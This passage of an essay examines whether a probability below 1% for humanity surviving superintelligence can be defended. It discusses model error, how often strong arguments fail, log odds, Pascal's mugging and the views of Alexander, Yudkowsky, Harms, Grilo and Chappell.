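Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if the argument against survival is wrong has to be more than 98% sure of that argument to put survival below 1%. If they think the chance is only 10%, they have to be more than 90% sure.

This correction matters only for extreme estimates. Someone who puts survival at 40% and then allows for a 2% chance of a mistake, with a 50% chance of survival if there is one, ends up at 40.2%. In Ord and colleagues' example, by contrast, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk rises to just over one in a million.

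### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2010, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument, but the confidence outside it should be much lower, because a programmer may have made an error or a staff member may have swapped the candidates' names when publishing the result.

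Alexander argues that if the model is broken, you should return to what you would have believed without it. If you would have given the incumbent a 50% chance, any doubt about the model moves your estimate towards 50%. This is his answer to the objection that the model is just as likely to be wrong in the other direction, so that the incumbent's true chance is even higher.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist's calculation that the odds against a living cell arising by chance are 10^4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well be right, but Alexander calls the creationist "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been" for taking the result as the probability that God made the cell, without allowing for the possibility that the calculation was irrelevant to how life began.

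He also points out that if you are 99% sure an argument is sound, it can reduce a probability by a factor of a hundred at most, however tiny the number it produces. So if someone would otherwise give humanity a 50% chance of survival, an argument for doom that they trust at 99% can lower that chance to no less than 0.5%. This is below the critic's minimum of 1%, so to establish that minimum, the critic has to show that the argument is likely enough to be wrong, not just that arguments can fail.

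### How often strong arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower bound for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly in rounding or copying.

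Arguments with many steps have more places to fail. One safety analysis of whether an American particle collider could destroy the Earth needed about 30 steps. Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one step was wrong. The analysis calculated a yearly risk of at most two in a billion, which is less than a millionth of that chance of error.

Checking the arithmetic won't catch every mistake, because a model can leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

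People's stated confidence is often unreliable too. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Advancing Certainty* recalled that in experiments with hard questions, people who claimed 99% confidence were wrong about 40% of the time. Alexander once took a similar test, claimed 96% confidence on ten questions and got two wrong, though ten questions are too few to show much.

In 2016 the forecaster Sam Wang was 99% confident that Hillary Clinton would win the US presidential election, which she lost. According to Washington Monthly, he assumed that the polls would be off by only about 0.8 percentage points. Assuming an error of five points, the same method gave 68%. This example shows how much a 99% forecast can depend on a single assumption, though one failure isn't enough to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

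The case for doom is harder to check than an election model or a collider report. Nobody has tested it on a system smarter than people, and it depends on several claims about AI all being true. If there are five such claims, being 98% sure of them all requires being about 99.6% sure of each, assuming the others are true. A 2% chance that the case fails therefore seems a small allowance for error.

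### Some things are more than 99% certain

A blanket rule against going above 99% would be silly. In 2020, nobody should have given the Republican candidate for the Senate in Wyoming less than a 99% chance of winning. Yudkowsky, quoted by de Blanc (2008) in *Infinite Certainty*, doubted that he could reach 99.99% confidence in statements like "53 is a prime number", because he would make more than one mistake in 10,000 independent statements of that sort. De Blanc told a story about someone who bet on which numbers were prime until he got one wrong, but that person was working in his head. With a calculator, most people could probably say which of the first thousand odd numbers are prime with at most one mistake.

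*Advancing Certainty* argues that people who worry about overconfidence often overcorrect. The belief that your model may be wrong needs reasons like any other belief. Pointing out that scientists such as Kelvin have been wrong before isn't enough, because people now know why he was wrong and can avoid his mistake. In the comments, its author gives the example of a marble statue that waves its hand because all its molecules happen to move the same way. Physicists can calculate that this is absurdly unlikely, and it would be strange to raise the probability to 1% just because people are often overconfident.

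A commenter added that anyone who saw a statue wave should suspect an elaborate prank, which might have a one in a million chance, long before suspecting that its molecules had happened to move together. So the physicists can be right about the molecules even though the chance of seeing a statue wave is far higher than their figure.

These examples are a good reason to reject a universal 1% minimum, but they don't help much with AI, because people have checked the methods for finding primes countless times and Wyoming has a long record of electing Republicans. There are also specific reasons to doubt the case for doom, since well-informed people reject different parts of it and forecasters, including experts, have repeatedly misjudged AI.

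Some pessimists accept that most people should keep substantial doubts. Max Harms, who works on alignment and is very pessimistic, replied to Adelstein in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026). Harms thinks non-experts are wrong to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial topic from one book. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent years looking for solutions and found none.

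Yudkowsky and Soares have evidence from those years that their readers lack, but it is mainly evidence that alignment is hard. Their failure to find an alignment method is much weaker evidence about whether an unaligned AI would leave some people alive, or whether governments would agree on a ban.

### A hundred exclusive possibilities

A 1% minimum for every hypothesis is impossible as well as unreasonable. If 200 people each buy a ticket in a lottery with one winner, giving each of them at least a 1% chance would bring the total to at least 200%. Harms gives a related example of a person who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and says 99% every time because it sounds modest. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century.

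Survival doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it covers many futures rather than one detailed story among hundreds. It includes every future in which AI doesn't cause human extinction, even those where nobody builds superintelligence. Survival and extinction are the only two possibilities, so both can have a probability of at least 1%.

But that doesn't establish the minimum either, because "Bob wins the lottery" also has only one alternative. Alexander explains that Bob's case is different because doubt about how lotteries work gives no reason to favour Bob. Someone may have fixed the draw, but they are no more likely to have fixed it for him than for anyone else. So even if our model of the lottery is wrong, his chance is still about one divided by the number of players. The argument for a 1% chance of survival therefore depends on what people should believe about survival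 if the case for doom fails.

The same test rules out a 1% minimum for many narrower survival scenarios. For example, no one has to assign 1% to the possibility that AI spares people because it wants to sell them to aliens, since someone could invent a hundred other stories like it.

### A failed argument might not save anyone

Yudkowsky thinks mistakes usually make things worse. In the April 2022 post that announced MIRI's strategy of "death with dignity", he compared AI to rocketry. When engineers misunderstand something fundamental, he argued, their first rocket explodes even sooner than they feared, rather than landing exactly on target using half the expected fuel.

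This warning is good for someone with a plan for survival, but less so for someone who is already sure the plan will fail. An engineer who gives a rocket a 0.1% chance of success can be too optimistic by at most 0.1 percentage points, so any large error must be toward pessimism. Still, most first rockets fail whichever theory the engineers believe, and survival might similarly be so hard to achieve that people would probably fail even if Yudkowsky's particular argument were wrong.

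A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Earth's survival of natural collisions is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed planets, observers would exist only on the planets that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the analysis and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe.

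Something similar could happen to the case for doom. Suppose half of its possible flaws are repairable and would leave humanity a 2% chance of survival, while the other half are serious and would leave 80%. The average is 41%, so a 1% chance of survival requires about a 2.4% chance that the argument fails. That is only slightly more than the 2% required if failure would leave even odds of survival.

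Several independent arguments for doom would lower the minimum further. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong, and they praise a later study of the Large Hadron Collider for using three in a row. If a pessimist had two independent arguments for doom, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. If humanity had even odds of survival in that case, the overall chance of survival would be 0.5%.

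The best way to defend a survival estimate below 1% is to combine several independent arguments for doom, but the main arguments aren't independent. The arguments that people will fail at alignment, at oversight and at stopping a takeover all depend on AI becoming vastly more capable than people. If it doesn't, all three probably fail. The ways AI could kill everyone without rebelling, such as an automated war, are more independent, but few people think any of them is close to certain.

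### From 0.1% to 1%

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody should be absolutely certain of anything. He converts probabilities into odds by dividing the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 to 1, and 90% becomes 9 to 1. As a probability approaches 100%, the odds grow without limit, so a person would need infinitely strong evidence to reach certainty.

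This rules out a survival chance of exactly zero, but it still allows one in a trillion. To compare tiny chances with larger ones, Yudkowsky uses the logarithm of the odds. Equal distances on this scale correspond to equally strong evidence. Doubling the odds adds one bit, and multiplying them by ten adds ten decibels.

A 0.1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 999, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Going from the first to the second multiplies the odds by about ten, which takes about 3.3 bits, or ten decibels, of evidence. The same amount of evidence would raise an estimate from 1% to about 9%, and repeating the step would raise it to about 51% and then to about 91%.

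Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 91% is more valuable than raising it from 0.1% to 1%, because among eight billion people it saves about 3.3 billion lives on average rather than 72 million.

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in log odds of survival. He thought the world's chances were so low that doubling them would only take them "from 0% to 0%", rounded. He thought people would lose heart if they counted only changes in probability, so he suggested valuing each bit of log odds they added. He said he had worked hardest when survival seemed around 50% likely, because each bit then made the biggest difference to the probability.

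He also warned against assuming that an unlikely scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. People who do this once tend to do it again whenever they meet another unpleasant fact. After three assumptions with a 10% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of being real.

The 1% minimum comes from many possible mistakes in the case for doom, and nobody knows which one is real. If there were 20 equally likely mistakes, and survival were equally likely after each, a plan that depended on one of them would be useful in only a twentieth of the futures in which humanity survives. Yudkowsky expected that if people survived, it would be because they had done sensible work in the world as it was and could take advantage when something unexpectedly went right.

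On the log-odds scale, optimists can be as extreme as pessimists. Adelstein's 2.6% chance of doom is about 16 decibels from even odds, while a 90% chance is less than ten. Harms makes a similar criticism without using decibels, saying that Adelstein calls the book overconfident when Adelstein's own view is arguably more confident.

### Does doom get a minimum too?

Vasco Grilo, who writes about global risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, is far more confident. Replying to *AI might kill everyone*, in which Adelstein puts the chance of doom at a few percent, Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is about one in ten million. In another discussion he said one in a million, roughly the risk of being killed by lightning in the same period. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which Axios reported, also covers ten years and is at least 100,000 times as high as either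 of Grilo's.

Grilo starts with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. Grilo argues that the risk for humans should be much lower, because they live all over the world and because the usual causes of mammal extinction, a changing climate and competition from other species, seem much less likely to wipe out humans. Grilo would become more worried if, for example, AI killed a million people in a year.

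The comparison with other mammals is easy to dispute, because none of them has built something cleverer than itself, and a superintelligence might be the sort of competitor that drives species extinct. Waiting for a million deaths is also risky if the first serious failure could kill everyone.

Grilo's figure depends on the history of mammals being a good guide to the next ten years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it isn't, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, a thousand times Grilo's lower estimate. To keep the risk at one in ten million, Grilo would have to be 99.999% sure that the history is a good guide. Leaving out the chance that it isn't is very close to the mistake that Ord and colleagues found in collider safety reports.

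But the formula doesn't automatically give doom a 1% minimum. A 1% risk of extinction within ten years might require a 10% chance that mammals are a bad guide and a 10% chance of extinction if they are. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near could reasonably reject both figures. The ten-year deadline makes the minimum for doom harder to reach, but not the critic's minimum for survival.

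In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. His 1% minimum applies to the arrival of superintelligence, so the minimum it implies for extinction is lower. If superintelligence led to extinction 30% of the time, that minimum would be 0.3%.

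One reader objected that any particular decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, and that today's models can't work out which skills they lack and learn them efficiently. The reader added that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what a planned computer could do, and that it took another hundred years for anyone to build a general-purpose electronic one. Chappell answered that Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still given rapid progress a 1% chance. He also thinks the present would surely count among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence, so it shouldn't be treated as an average decade. Another reader calculated that a 25% chance of AGI within a century, spread evenly, gives 2.5% per decade, and that cutting this fivefold to be cautious about the next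 decade still leaves 0.5%.

A third participant asked whether one should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being right, since it has about 1.2 billion followers, including far more scientists and philosophers than expect AGI soon. The reply was that supernatural claims conflict with known physics and AGI doesn't. That distinction is fair, but the comparison does show that the number of clever people who believe something can't alone justify a minimum.

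### Uncertainty isn't safety

Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the common argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of making this argument. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that society should go ahead with developing AI.

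Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that there was nothing to worry about. He then considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument.

The first is to say that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the risk from this one must be low. Alexander answers with another comparison, in which a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor disappeared every time. (His comparison has its own weakness, since some of those predecessors probably evolved into their successors and weren't wiped out by them.)

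The second method is to list a hundred possible outcomes and give each an equal share. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, so the outcome in which they kill everyone gets only a 1% chance. But anyone can make that figure as small as they like by adding more harmless outcomes to the list. The last method is to treat anything unproven as impossible, as some doctors did early in the Covid pandemic, before anyone had shown that the virus spread between people.

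The critic on LessWrong also bases hope on ignorance, but avoids the same fallacy by claiming less. Our inability to predict the outcome doesn't show that we'll probably live, but it does mean we can't be 99.9% sure we'll die, unless there is some special reason for certainty. Real uncertainty should make both optimistic and pessimistic estimates less extreme.

Alexander says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a 50% probability. This would support a 50% chance of survival if the case for doom fails, but people know far more about AI than about bloxors, and many of them would give survival a higher chance.

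### Pascal's mugging

If you must take seriously every disaster you can't rule out, a stranger could get your wallet by threatening to destroy a trillion worlds with magic. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm would be so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify paying. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and some people think the worry about AI is an example.

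Ord and colleagues respond to a version of this objection, that their method would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about the Large Hadron Collider in *When Not To Use Probabilities*. The collider might destroy the world in some unforeseen way, but it might also produce knowledge that saves it. He would be much more alarmed by a device with a well-defined one in a million chance of destroying the world.

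AI is unlike the pencil because people can describe how it might cause extinction, and much of the mechanism requires nothing supernatural. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more simply that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". This answers somebody who accepts a risk of 1% or 5% and still calls it a mugging, but it won't persuade Grilo, who thinks the probability is tiny.

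Even a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction isn't obviously small enough to ignore. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 800 deaths on average, and a 1% risk amounts to 80 million. A government would spend money to prevent 800 deaths, though it probably wouldn't give the problem much attention.

Yudkowsky's point about the collider limits what a minimum can establish. AI might prevent a pandemic or some other catastrophe, so being unable to rule out doom doesn't show that stopping AI is safer than continuing. To show that, people need to compare the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues with the probability if it stops.

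### The minimum that holds

A person should give humanity at least a 1% chance of survival if the probability that the case for doom fails, multiplied by the chance of survival when it does, is at least 1%. The laws of probability don't require this minimum of everyone, and someone who is 99.9% sure of the case for doom can consistently go below it.

Even a fairly pessimistic person would meet this condition. A 5% chance that the case for extinction fails in a way that matters, multiplied by a 20% chance of survival if it does, gives exactly 1%. A lower estimate requires either more confidence than anyone has justified in an untested argument about minds that don't exist yet, or a second, largely separate reason to expect extinction. Neither Yudkowsky's failed search for an alignment method nor the rocket comparison provides that second reason.

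A minimum probability is easier to defend for bare survival than for better outcomes. If the case for doom fails because an AI turns out to care slightly about people, humanity may survive without any power. Someone who gives survival a 1% chance could therefore give a free and flourishing future a much lower one.

The reasoning for allowing for error may also be mistaken, as Ord and colleagues admit about their own paper. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that puts the chance of survival at one in a billion, and sees only a 10% chance that this way of allowing for error is right. If allowing for error would raise the chance of survival to 1%, the pessimist's overall estimate is still about 0.1%, a million times the argument's figure.

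Whether a 1% minimum can also be defended for the probability of doom depends on the period the estimate covers. Over the coming centuries, it is hard to see how anyone could be more than 99% sure that humanity will never build a superintelligence that kills everyone, since that would take great confidence either that nobody will build one or that it will be safe. Over the next ten years, someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive can reasonably put the risk below 1%. But if they give its arrival even a 1% chance, an overall risk of one in ten million implies that a superintelligence that did arrive would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction within those ten years.
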